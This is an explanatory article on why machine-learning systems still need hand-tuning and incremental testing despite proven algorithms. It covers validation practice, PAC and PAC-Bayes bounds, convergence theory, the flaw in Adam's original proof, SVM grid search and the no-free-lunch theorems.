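# Hand-tuning and incremental testing in machine learning: why proven algorithms still need trial and error, and what this means for verification

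## Learning algorithms, their settings, and how practitioners adjust them

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program works out its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Mathematicians have proved theorems about many of the procedures involved, but the people who build working systems still spend much of their time on trial and error. They choose settings, run the training, look at the result, change something and run it again. *Hand-tuning* means making these choices by judgement for one application. It is usually done by *incremental testing*, in which the builder makes a series of small changes, measures the effect of each, and keeps or drops them one at a time. In the introduction to Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023) complain of an "astonishing amount of toil and guesswork" in getting neural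 networks to work well. They add that hardly anyone writes the recipes down, because researchers leave the process out of papers to present a cleaner story and engineers on commercial projects rarely have time to describe it.

### What the algorithm learns and what a person sets

To build a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, developers might collect 10,000 photographs and label each one. The program they want is a *model*, a mathematical function that takes the brightness of every pixel and returns a probability for "cat" and a probability for "dog". Today that function is usually a neural network. A grey picture of 64 by 64 pixels enters the network as a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a grid of numbers, called the *weights*, and then applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as turning every negative result into zero. Stacked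 layers can represent very complicated functions. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guessing.

Training changes the weights so as to make one number small. That number is the *loss*, and it measures how wrong the model is. A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. If the model gives 90% to "cat" for a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 0.1; at 50% it is 0.7, and at 1% it is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. The standard *learning algorithm* is gradient descent. For every weight, it works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little, and then it moves all the weights a short way downhill:

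new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Training repeats this step many thousands of times. The *optimizer* is the rule for the step, and the *learning rate* sets how long the step is. Suppose a toy model has a single weight *w* and the loss is *w*², which is lowest at zero. The slope is 2*w*, so each step multiplies *w* by (1 − 2 × learning rate). The same algorithm behaves very differently depending on the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight shrinks by a fifth at every step and soon comes close to zero. With 0.0001, it covers less than a fifth of the distance to zero in a thousand steps. With exactly 1, it jumps between *w* and −*w* forever, and with anything larger, each step lands further from zero than the last.

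Training returns a *trained model*, the particular function with its final weights. Training sets all of these weights, of which a large network has billions. People choose nearly everything else, and these choices are the *settings*, or hyperparameters. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, notes the grant-maker compiled from interviews in March and April 2015, lists five examples: the learning rate, the loss function, the number of training steps, the number of neurons in each layer and the number of layers. According to the notes, one reason gradient descent cannot simply choose the settings is that many of them do not vary smoothly. For example, a network cannot have 7.3 layers, so there is no slope to follow from seven layers to eight.

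### Training, validation and test data

A network with enough weights can memorise its training photographs and still fail on new ones, so builders divide their data. Of the 10,000 photographs, 8,000 might serve as *training data*, which gradient descent uses to fit the weights. Another 1,000 are *validation data*, which the builders use to compare settings. They train one model per setting and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes on these new photographs. That choice favours a model that happens to suit those 1,000 photographs, so the builders measure the chosen model again on the last 1,000, the *test data*, which they have not used in any decision. The test score stays reliable only as long as nobody changes the system because of it.

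The term "validation set" is used loosely in the field. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) describes a workflow of nine stages, from stating requirements to monitoring the deployed model. It places the tuning of settings in the training stage and uses "validation set" for the held-out data in the evaluation that follows. The name matters less than whether anyone used the data to make a choice.

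### The settings of a current system

A modern system has many more than five settings. Most of the largest are language models, which learn to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, but the scheme of model, loss and gradient descent is the one above. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) records how the company built SmolLM3, a language model with three billion weights, and prints the settings file for the smaller model on which its engineers tried out most architectural ideas. Some of its entries:

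| Setting | What it fixes | Value in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The shape of the function | 16 layers, with 2,048 numbers to represent each token |
| Optimizer | The rule for each step | AdamW |
| Learning-rate schedule | The length of the steps over time | Up to 0.0005 over 2,000 steps, then down to 0.00005 over 18,000 |
| Batch size | How much text each step averages over | About 1.5 million tokens |
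| Data mixture | What the model trains on | 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code, 10% mathematics |

AdamW is a version of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step for each weight based on past slopes, and it has further constants to set. Several 2026 projects combine it with a newer optimizer, Muon. In both *Byte Language Models* (2026) and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Muon updates the large weight matrices and AdamW handles the remaining weights, which leaves two learning rates to choose. The *Byte Language Models* team neither tuned the batch size nor scaled it with the model. Practitioners often leave settings untuned to save work, but they still have to choose a value for each one.

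According to *MLtuner* (2018), people who trained image classifiers found it important to lower the learning rate as training went on. Some cut the rate by hand whenever the accuracy stopped rising. Others multiplied the rate by a fixed factor at regular intervals. This removed the need to watch the accuracy, but the factor was even harder to choose than the learning rate itself because it affected every later step. Practitioners often had to train the model to completion several times to find a good factor. Automatic adjustment of data mixtures also involves choosing settings. In *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), a controller adjusts how much each kind of text counts towards the loss during training, but it has constants of its own, one of which the researchers fixed at 0.99.

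In *reinforcement learning* the model takes actions and training raises its total reward, so someone has to decide what earns reward. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trains language models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The penalty for an invalid action is a design decision that changes what the model learns to avoid, and it is ten times larger in WebShop (0.1) than in ALFWorld (0.01).

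The last group of settings lies outside the model's weights. A deployed language model works from a *prompt*, the text it receives before and with the user's request. It runs inside software, often called a harness, that supplies tools, stores earlier steps and controls when to try again. Builders adjust the prompt and the harness by the same trial and error. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) points out that an elaborate harness makes it hard to measure its contribution separately from the model's ability.

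### One cycle of incremental testing

The 2015 notes describe this kind of work at Baidu, where Amodei was then working on speech recognition. The best systems got about 30% of words wrong in noisy conditions and 6 to 7% in clean ones, and reducing the error rate about fourfold seemed likely to lead to far wider use. On a typical day, the researchers began by building a system and trying it on a demonstration server. They analysed its strengths and weaknesses and considered test sets that their data might not represent. Then they formed a hypothesis about what caused the errors and looked for changes that might remove them.

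Open Philanthropy's notes on Amodei's work describe making small changes to a network's architecture as "more of an art than a science right now." The wording is the note-taker's, and it applies only to choices such as the number and shape of the layers, the loss function and the order of the training examples. According to the notes, presenting easy examples before hard ones often worked better, but researchers had very little theory to explain why.

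Practitioners have since written the routine down as a procedure. *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a chapter of Google's tuning playbook, describes four repeating steps: pick a goal for the next round of experiments, design the round, learn from the results, and decide whether to adopt the change. In the cats and dogs example, a round might go as follows.

1. The current best version, the *baseline*, has six layers and gets 91% of the validation photographs right. The builder suspects that six layers are too few and decides to try eight.
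2. The best learning rate generally depends on the architecture, so a comparison at a single rate could mislead. The builder trains both versions at several rates and takes the best run of each.
3. The eight-layer version reaches 92%. Two runs with identical settings also differ, because the random starting weights and the order of the photographs differ, so the builder repeats the best run a few times to see how large that scatter is.
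4. If the gain stands out from the scatter and is worth the extra complexity, eight layers become the new baseline. Otherwise the builder goes back to six and tries something else.

Engineers at Hugging Face had a rule to change one thing at a time, and only if a test showed that the change helped. They had learned to distrust their intuitions. For example, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, probably because the papers' style is so narrow, even though they seem like ideal training text. The company's SmolLM3 model took more than 100 trial runs. Those runs, one restart and some debugging used 161,280 GPU hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor), compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

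A program can now take the practitioner's place in the tuning loop. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent states one hypothesis, edits the code, trains a model and reads the result. It keeps an improvement as the new baseline and reverts any other change. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) includes the instructions for a similar loop in medical AI. The agent must keep a change that performs equally well with simpler code, discard any run that exceeds its time limit by more than ten minutes, and leave the test data alone until the loop has ended. It is also advised to learn from the playbook by Godbole and colleagues. Such loops can measure more than accuracy. One task in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) is to speed up the training of a small image classifier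 while still reaching a required accuracy.

Tuning by hand is still common. In *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 practitioners and then surveyed 71. More of the 71 had used manual tuning than any automatic method, though most had used at least three methods. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it by email and social media, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Interviewees said that tuning by hand taught them how their model behaved, because they could guess at the effect of a setting and check the guess at once. But nobody else can repeat the search, because a log keeps the values and not the hunches behind them. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) also notes this weakness.

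### Fine-tuning and debugging are different jobs

*Fine-tuning* continues to adjust a trained model's weights on new data. For example, someone might take a network trained on millions of general photographs and train it a little longer on cats and dogs. Fine-tuning has its own settings, which also need tuning. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), the researchers tried 18 learning rates, from 0.00001 to 5, for the initial training of their language models. For fine-tuning, they tried a separate set of six, none above 0.00005, chose among them using validation data, and reported the result on test data.

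*Debugging* looks for a mistake that makes the program do something its writer did not intend. In tuning, the program runs as intended, and engineers look for the best of many legitimate settings. Both problems can first show up as a disappointing score. SmolLM3 had already trained on a trillion tokens when the engineers saw that it was doing worse than they expected. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) attributes this to a bug in which the processors sharing the model all started from the same random seed, when each should have had its own. The team corrected the code and restarted the run. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) likewise warns that an experiment may fail because of the training environment or the harness rather than a bad model. According to Google, a training loss that rises during training usually points to a bug. Engineers also write ordinary software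 tests for their training code. These can catch an invalid input or a memory leak but cannot find the best learning rate.

This trial and error raises two questions. If mathematicians have proved that a learning algorithm works, why must anyone still try 18 learning rates, or more than 100 variants of one model? The second question concerns *verification*, which means showing, by proof or other strong evidence, that a system meets an exact statement of what it must and must not do. If a system performs well because of a long series of trials, and its builders keep changing it, what can anyone verify about it, and how long does the result hold?

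## What a mathematical proof about a learning algorithm guarantees

A proof about a learning algorithm usually gives either a *statistical* guarantee or an *optimization* guarantee. A statistical guarantee limits how far a model's error on its training examples can be from its *true error*, the share of mistakes it would make on all the data the same source could supply. An optimization guarantee limits how many steps the optimizer needs during training to bring the loss, or sometimes only the slope of the loss, down to a given level. A builder needs favorable results of both kinds, so a single proof rarely establishes that an algorithm will work in practice.

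### How many examples a statistical guarantee needs

The simplest statistical guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let H be the set of all models that training could return, and |H| the number of models in it.

Start with one model, picked before anyone looks at the data, and *n* independent examples. The model's error on them is an average of *n* zeros and ones, like the share of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that such an average lands more than ε away from its true value:

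P(|measured error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Training, however, picks its model after seeing the data, and it favours models whose error came out low, perhaps by luck. The proof therefore has to cover every candidate at once. The chance that at least one of the |H| models strays is no larger than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Call the acceptable chance of failure δ. Requiring the sum to stay below δ and solving for *n* gives

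n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

With enough training examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ ("probably") that training error and true error differ by at most ε ("approximately") for every model in the class H.

A network of one million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With ε = δ = 0.01, ln(2/δ) is 5.3 and the denominator is 0.0002, so the formula gives about 110 billion labelled photographs. For a single model picked in advance, ln|H| is zero and the formula gives about 26,500, so nearly all of the 110 billion are needed because the model is chosen from so many candidates.

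The guarantee holds for every model in H at once, so it does not depend on how anyone chose the final model. Trying 18 learning rates does not weaken it, because every run ends at a model in H. Adding a second architecture of the same size doubles H, which adds 0.7 to a numerator of 22 million. But the theorem limits only the gap between the error on the training photographs and the error on all other photographs. A network that has barely moved from its random starting weights may get half of each wrong and still satisfy the guarantee. Someone still has to find the settings that make the training error small.

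The guarantee also requires the examples to be drawn independently from the same source as the data the model will be used on. If the photos of cats and dogs come from one camera and the users have another, the theorem does not apply.

### Vacuous and non-vacuous bounds

Nobody has 110 billion photographs of cats and dogs. With 8,000, solving the formula for ε gives about 37, so the true error is at most the training error plus 3,700 percentage points. This bound is correct but useless, because no error rate exceeds 100%. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a bound of this family "may be valid but numerically loose".

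A vacuous bound is not evidence that a model is bad. Classical bounds suggest that smaller models should do better on new data, yet networks with far more weights than training examples do very well, which Qi (2026) describes as a paradox in *Conjugate Learning Theory*. The bound must hold even for the worst member of H, which training evidently does not return.

One way to tighten the bound is to give models unequal shares of the allowed failure probability δ, which the proof above divides equally. The shares must be fixed before anyone sees the data and add up to no more than one. For a model *h* with share P(h), ln(1/P(h)) then replaces ln|H| in the formula. A natural choice is to give larger shares to models with shorter descriptions. If *h* takes C bits to write down in some code fixed beforehand, its share is 2^(−C) and the term becomes C × ln 2. With ε = δ = 0.01, a trained model that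 compresses to 3,000 bits needs about 10 million examples, which is some 400 times as many as a model picked in advance but less than a ten-thousandth of the earlier figure of 110 billion. This idea and its extension to random mixtures of models are known as PAC-Bayes.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) computed a bound for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights. They kept the original weights fixed and counted only the bits needed to describe the change made by further training. They first trained a "teacher" in the ordinary way, with rewards from a program that checks the answers. Then they trained a "student" to imitate the teacher through a tiny adapter, an add-on with very few adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. They tried three learning rates and kept the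 one with the highest training reward. This search did not weaken the bound, because the bound depends only on the final student.

Their penalty has nearly the form derived above. With their 456,285 mathematics questions, a change that took 5,000 bits to write down would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about seven percentage points, and a change to a million 32-bit weights would lower it by more than 500. In four domains, from mathematics to database queries, the guaranteed accuracy came within 6 to 11% of the accuracy the student reached, and it exceeded the untrained base model's accuracy by 9 to 51%.

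These are strong numbers for a model of this size, but the students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, so the model with the guarantee is less accurate than the model without one. An ordinary adapter on the same base model gave vacuous bounds no matter how coarsely the researchers rounded it. The theorem also assumes that the base model is fixed before anyone draws the questions. That assumption would fail if the base model's original training data included some of the questions, many of which came from published collections. Zhu and colleagues point out that deployed models are often orders of magnitude larger, and that nobody has shown that models of that size can be compressed enough without losing accuracy.

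Compression changes the model, and builders usually want a guarantee for the network they already have. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) get one by training a second, simpler model that has a tight error bound, then measuring how often the two models disagree on fresh examples, which need no labels. The original network can be wrong only where the simpler model is wrong or the two disagree, so its true error is at most the sum of those two rates, plus a margin for the finite sample.

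One test used a ResNet18, a standard image network, which misclassified 5.84% of test pictures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. An older kind of bound, based on the size of the weights, gave an upper limit on the error of 3.8 × 10^21 percent, which guarantees nothing because error cannot exceed 100%. The bounds for the stand-in networks ranged from 82% down to 17%. One stand-in, built by compression, added a learned adapter of about 30 bytes to a network already trained on half the training data. Even after an extensive search over settings, the adapter that gave the best bound was so small that it hardly improved that network, if at all. Obtaining the guarantee therefore also required tuning, and that tuning worked against accuracy.

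Language models' loss is often measured in *bits per token*, where each extra bit means that the model gave the right token half the probability. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds this loss by counting the internal features that a model uses, instead of its weights. The certificates are technically non-vacuous, though barely so for GPT-2 Small. Its certified loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 29,000. A blind guess would give it 1 in 50,000, and the model's measured loss corresponds to 1 in 165. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the same bound was vacuous.

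| Model | Measured | Guaranteed | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, error (Bazinet and colleagues) | 5.84% | 17.4% | 90% |
| GPT-2 Small, bits per token (*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*) | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, bits per token (same paper) | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The 17.4% in the table comes from a stand-in trained on a random part of the data and measured on the rest, so the best certificate in that study depends largely on held-out data. The ordinary test set gives a tighter guarantee. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, and for a single finished model the PAC formula puts the true error within 1.6 percentage points of the measured error at 99% confidence. This guarantees a true error of at most about 7.5% without any theory of neural networks, but it holds only if nobody has used those pictures to make a choice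 about the model.

The same arithmetic applies to prompts, which builders also tune. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000^100 possible values, and with 1,000 examples the formula allows a gap of 74 percentage points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes more generally that the number of possible prompts can make such bounds vacuous when data are scarce. Its remedy is again to use unequal shares, giving larger ones to prompts that look plausible in advance.

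### When gradient descent converges

Optimization guarantees leave new data aside and ask whether training gets the loss down. The cleanest case is a quadratic loss with one weight, (L/2)*w*². Its slope is L*w*. The number L is the *curvature*, the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves. One step of gradient descent gives

new w = w − learning rate × Lw = (1 − learning rate × L) × w

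The weight shrinks towards the minimum at zero exactly when the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which means that the learning rate must be above zero and below 2/L. (The toy loss *w*² in the introduction has L = 2, which is why a learning rate of 1 was the breaking point there.) With L = 10 the limit is 0.2. At 0.19 the factor is −0.9 and at 0.21 it is −1.1. Starting from *w* = 1:

| Learning rate | After 1 step | After 2 | After 10 | After 50 |
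|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 1.21 | 2.59 | 117 |

Raising the learning rate by about a tenth can take a run from one the theorem covers to one that diverges. With many weights, the steepest direction limits how large the learning rate can be, and the flattest direction determines how long training takes. Suppose a second direction has curvature 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.19, each step shortens the remaining distance along it by only 0.19%, so covering 99% of the way takes about 2,400 steps. Using the theorem also requires knowing L, the upper bound on the curvature, which nobody knows in advance for a real network.

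Quadratics are one kind of *convex* loss, a bowl-shaped function whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Logistic regression, which is in effect a network with a single layer, also has a convex loss. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, proves this by writing the loss's curvature as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. Any point where the slope is zero is therefore a global minimum, so an algorithm that reaches such a point has found the best possible weights. The argument no longer holds when the network has a second layer.

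### What "reaches a stationary point" means

A *stationary point* is a point where the slope is zero in every direction. For non-convex losses, convergence theorems usually lead to such a point and no further. The standard argument is short. Suppose that the slope never changes faster than L times the distance moved. Then a step with learning rate 1/L lowers the loss by at least the squared slope divided by 2L. The loss cannot fall below some floor, so the steps cannot all be large. After T steps, at least one of the points visited must satisfy

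squared slope ≤ 2L × (starting loss − floor) / T

With L = 10, a floor of zero and a starting loss of 2.3 (the loss of a ten-way classifier that guesses), this guarantees a slope of 0.01 or less somewhere within the first 460,000 steps. It does not guarantee that the loss at that point is low. According to Qi, the classical theory cannot distinguish a local minimum from a saddle point (a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others), or even from a maximum.

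The smallest two-layer network shows the problem. It multiplies its input by a weight *a* and the result by a weight *b*, and it should learn to return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, the loss is (1 − *ab*)², which is zero for any pair with *ab* = 1. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches such a pair from *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4. From *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5, both weights converge to 0, where the loss is 1 and has zero slope in both weights. The theorem holds in both cases. A random start almost never lies exactly on the line that leads to this bad point, but gradient descent that starts close to the line can stay near the point for a long time.

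This small network also violates the assumption that a single L bounds the curvature everywhere, because the curvature along *a* is 2*b*², which grows without limit as *b* does. Mu and Klabjan (2026) point out in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* that the same is true of neural networks in general. Many earlier theorems avoid this problem by using extremely wide networks, whose weights hardly move during training, and some of these theorems guarantee a training loss of zero. Other proofs don't require the weights to stay nearly fixed, but they still need very wide networks. According to Mu and Klabjan, a 2026 theorem by Yuqing Wang requires the width to exceed the number of training examples times the number of inputs. For 8,000 photographs of 4,096 pixels each, that means a layer of almost 33 million neurons.

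Mu and Klabjan's theorem covers fully connected networks of any width and depth, from any starting weights, if the nonlinear operation is smooth. They let the learning rate fall as the weights grow and prove that the smallest squared slope seen in T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/D), where D is the number of layers. For four layers, dividing this bound by ten takes 10,000 times as many steps. The theorem guarantees only an approach to a stationary point, where the slope is zero, and that point may be infinitely far away. In one of their experiments, a two-layer network's loss levelled off at a higher value than the losses of deeper networks, while its weights kept growing for 1,000 passes through the data. They think the network was heading for a stationary point at infinity. The loss e^(−w) behaves this way, since its slope fades as *w* grows but never reaches zero.

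The theorem gives an explicit formula for the learning rate, but the formula's constants can make the rate too low to use. For the four-layer network that the researchers trained on CIFAR-10, where each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, they put it below 0.0000000002. In the experiments, the researchers kept the formula's dependence on the weights and the loss but replaced the constants with a single number to be tuned. This version was faster and more stable than comparable fixed learning rates. The proof therefore provided a useful rule for how the learning rate should vary during training, but the researchers still had to find its overall size by trial and error.

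### Proofs that miss the algorithm in use

The optimizer Adam shows that a published proof can be wrong. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba presented Adam in 2015 with a convergence theorem for convex losses, and the optimizer quickly became a default choice for training neural networks. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018), by Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar, exposed an error in the proof. Shulgin (2026) writes in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* that the original analysis "had gaps", and later work had to clarify when methods of this type converge.

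Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared slopes. The proof relied on the effective step length never increasing, but it can grow again as a large slope fades from the running average. Suppose the slope for one weight repeats the pattern 3, −1, −1 because the batches of data differ. The average slope is positive, so the weight should fall. Suppose also that the running average keeps only a tenth of its old value at each step, leaving out Adam's other refinements. Once the pattern settles, the three moves are −1.05, +0.76 and +0.97 times the learning rate. The largest slope is scaled down so much that the two smaller ones outweigh it, and the weight rises by 0.68 learning rates per cycle for as long as training lasts.

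Reddi and his co-authors proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that divides by the largest running average seen so far. In this example it moves the weight by −0.35 learning rates per cycle, which is the right direction. A longer memory also helps plain Adam, which moves the weight by about −0.52 when the memory setting is the usual 0.999 instead of 0.1. Yushun Zhang and colleagues later proved, in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules* (2022), that the original algorithm gets near a stationary point if its memory is long enough, though how long depends on the problem. Even the repaired guarantee therefore depends on a setting. Practitioners had used Adam successfully for years with a faulty proof, so its success was not evidence that the proof was right, and finding the fault did not show that their models were bad.

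A correct proof can also be about a different algorithm from the one used in practice. *Dynamic Learning Rate Scheduling based on Loss Changes Leads to Faster Convergence* (Subramanian, Krishnamoorthy and Murthy, 2025) introduces GreedyLR, a rule that adjusts the learning rate during training. GreedyLR divides the learning rate by a factor F between 0 and 1 when the loss falls, which makes the steps longer, and multiplies it by F when the loss rises. The paper's appendix gives a convergence theorem and a formula for the best factor, F = 1 − 1/L.

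The limitations section of the GreedyLR paper describes a "significant gap" between the theory and the algorithm used in practice. The analysis covers plain gradient descent on random samples of the data, for smooth convex losses, whereas modern training mostly uses optimizers such as AdamW on non-convex losses. The working version of GreedyLR also smooths the loss over a window, waits before adjusting the learning rate and keeps the rate within limits. The theory leaves out most of these steps.

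The theorem would be weak even if its assumptions held. Its bound on the remaining loss has two parts, and only one shrinks as training continues. The other is the square of the largest learning rate, times L, divided by twice the smallest learning rate. If the largest rate is 1/L and the smallest is a tenth of that, this part equals 5, more than twice the loss of a ten-way classifier that guesses. The printed proof also seems to contain an error, replacing a subtracted quantity with an upper bound where the inequality needs a lower one, so it would be unwise to treat the result as established.

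The case for GreedyLR therefore rests on experiments. In comparisons on models of up to 500 million weights, Subramanian and colleagues found it as good as or better than the usual schedules 87% of the time and clearly better 24% of the time. Since L is typically unknown, they also found a workable F by experiment, trying four values on a model of two billion weights. With F = 0.25, the loss rose from 2.28 to 7.78. With 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99, the final losses were within 1.5% of one another.

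Shulgin argues for analysing the procedure that people actually run. His example is Muon, an algorithm that reshapes each update of a weight matrix so that no direction dominates. Doing this exactly takes a lot of computation, so working code uses a few rounds of approximation, whereas idealized analyses assume the exact version. Shulgin included the approximation error in the proof and found that a cruder approximation calls for a smaller learning rate, which his experiments on a small language model confirmed. Anyone who changes the number of rounds should therefore retune the learning rate.

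## Why a proven algorithm still has to be tuned

The support vector machine (SVM), a classifier from the 1990s, is a simpler example of the need for tuning than a neural network. Its training problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution for any given settings, whatever the starting point. The SVM's accuracy still depends heavily on those settings, which training does not choose.

### What convexity leaves open in a support vector machine

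An SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary. Training minimizes

½‖w‖² + C × (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

The weights *w* determine the boundary, and a small ‖w‖ means a wide margin between the classes. Each ξ measures how far one training example falls short of the margin on its own side. The constant C sets how heavily training penalizes those shortfalls.

A flat boundary is often too simple, so users add a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two examples are. The kernel in effect moves the data into a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary corresponds to a curved one in the original data. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF):

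K(x, x′) = exp(−γ × squared distance between x and x′)

The width setting γ controls how fast similarity fades with distance. For two examples at distance 1, γ = 8 gives a similarity of 0.0003, and γ = 2^−15 gives 0.99997. The solver finds the exact optimum for both values, but at the high value each example resembles only itself, so the SVM can memorize the training labels and learn nothing about the space between examples. At the low value, the examples look so similar that the SVM can hardly tell them apart unless C is very large.

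Minimizing the same formula over C as well would not give a useful value. With *w* at zero, every ξ can equal 1, so the minimum is at most C × n, which falls to zero as C does. A program that minimized over C would therefore set it to zero and ignore the labels.

The units of the data matter too, because the kernel is computed from distances between data points. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its contribution to the squared distance by a million. Users therefore first scale every feature to a common range.

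Hsu, Chang and Lin (2003), in *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification*, give beginners a recipe: scale the data, take the RBF kernel, and search a grid for C and γ. Their example grid has 11 values of C, from 2^−5 to 2^15, and 10 values of γ, from 2^−15 to 2^3, each four times the last. For each of the 110 pairs, five-fold cross-validation splits the training data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. That makes 550 trainings, plus a final one on all the training data with the winning pair. The guide compares the steps on three data sets that users had sent in:

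| Data set | Default settings, raw data | Default settings, scaled data | Scaled and tuned | Best C and γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astroparticle physics | 66.9% | 96.2% | 96.9% | 2 and 2 |
| Bioinformatics | 56.5% | 78.5% | 85.2% | 2 and 0.5 |
| Vehicle | 2.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% | 128 and 0.125 |

On the physics data, scaling produced nearly all of the improvement in accuracy, and the grid search added less than a percentage point. On the bioinformatics data, the search added almost seven points, though the resulting 85.2% is probably a little high because it is the best of 110 scores on the same examples. The vehicle figures deserve less weight because an accuracy of 2.4% on two classes is far worse than random guessing, which suggests that the 41 test examples had a very different mix of classes from the training data.

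Lin's lecture slides, *Support Vector Machines*, reproduce the message that came with the physics data, in which a user complained of "astonishingly bad results", an accuracy of 75.2%. The user had fixed C at 10. Lin scaled the training and test data together, so that both used the same ranges, and then ran the grid search. The guide reports that on another user's traffic-light data, accuracy was 69% when the two files were scaled separately and 89% when they shared a scale.

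The search does not need to be very fine. On the *german* data set, the coarse grid reached 77.5% accuracy. A second, 17-by-17 grid around the best point took another 1,445 trainings and reached 77.6%. The choice of kernel can also be unimportant. With 7,129 gene measurements on 72 leukemia samples, the linear kernel got one more sample right than the tuned RBF kernel.

For each of the 110 pairs of settings, the convexity theorem guarantees the best boundary those settings allow, but it does not determine which pair suits the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, make the same point about learning algorithms in general. They argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate models that someone has chosen, and are guaranteed only to do well relative to that set.

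### Does the no-free-lunch theorem make tuning unavoidable?

People often cite the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, as proof that no settings, and no automatic rule for choosing them, can work for every problem.

1. An algorithm that sees only the training data makes the same predictions whenever those data are the same.
2. Many different rules agree with the training data. Taken together, they give every possible answer for an unseen input equally often.
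3. All these rules count equally as problems that the algorithm might face.
4. Averaged over them, every algorithm therefore does exactly as well as guessing on unseen inputs. If it beats guessing on some problems, it loses by as much on others.
5. So a builder who wants to beat guessing on one application must bring in something from outside the data that fits that application.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the counting with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell) make eight kinds of bowl. Someone who has tasted six kinds still has four possible ways to label the other two as tasty or not. Whatever an algorithm predicts for those two, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases and neither right in one.

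Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general version in a few lines and give an example with the numbers 0 to 18. An unknown function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0, from the rule f(x) = x. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with 19 added or subtracted until the result lies between 0 and 18, also fits all three observations, and it returns 9 for 0. Each rule belongs to a family of 361 candidates, so a bound based on the number of candidates is the same for both. Of all the functions that fit the data, 19^15 return 0 for 0, and the same number return 9.

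The theorem also applies to tuning. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists with the same list of algorithms. One uses cross-validation and keeps the algorithm with the lowest error, while the other uses "anti-cross-validation" and keeps the one with the highest. Each procedure is a rule that turns data into predictions, so over all possible problems the two do equally well on unseen inputs. Experience from earlier projects does not help either. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as a training example and the next problem as the unseen input, and the same counting argument applies.

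The theorem is a poor argument for tuning because it assumes that all problems count equally, and tuning helps only if that assumption is false. If it were true, Hsu's grid search would be no better than deliberately keeping the worst of the 110 pairs.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the assumption that every labelling deserves equal weight. Under it, the next label is a fifty-fifty guess however many examples someone has seen, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They say Wolpert has given no reason to accept this. Wolpert answers that equal weighting is a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. He adds that showing the real distribution of problems to be uneven would not by itself justify any algorithm, since an uneven distribution could favour anti-cross-validation. An algorithm does well only if its assumptions match the problems it is used on.

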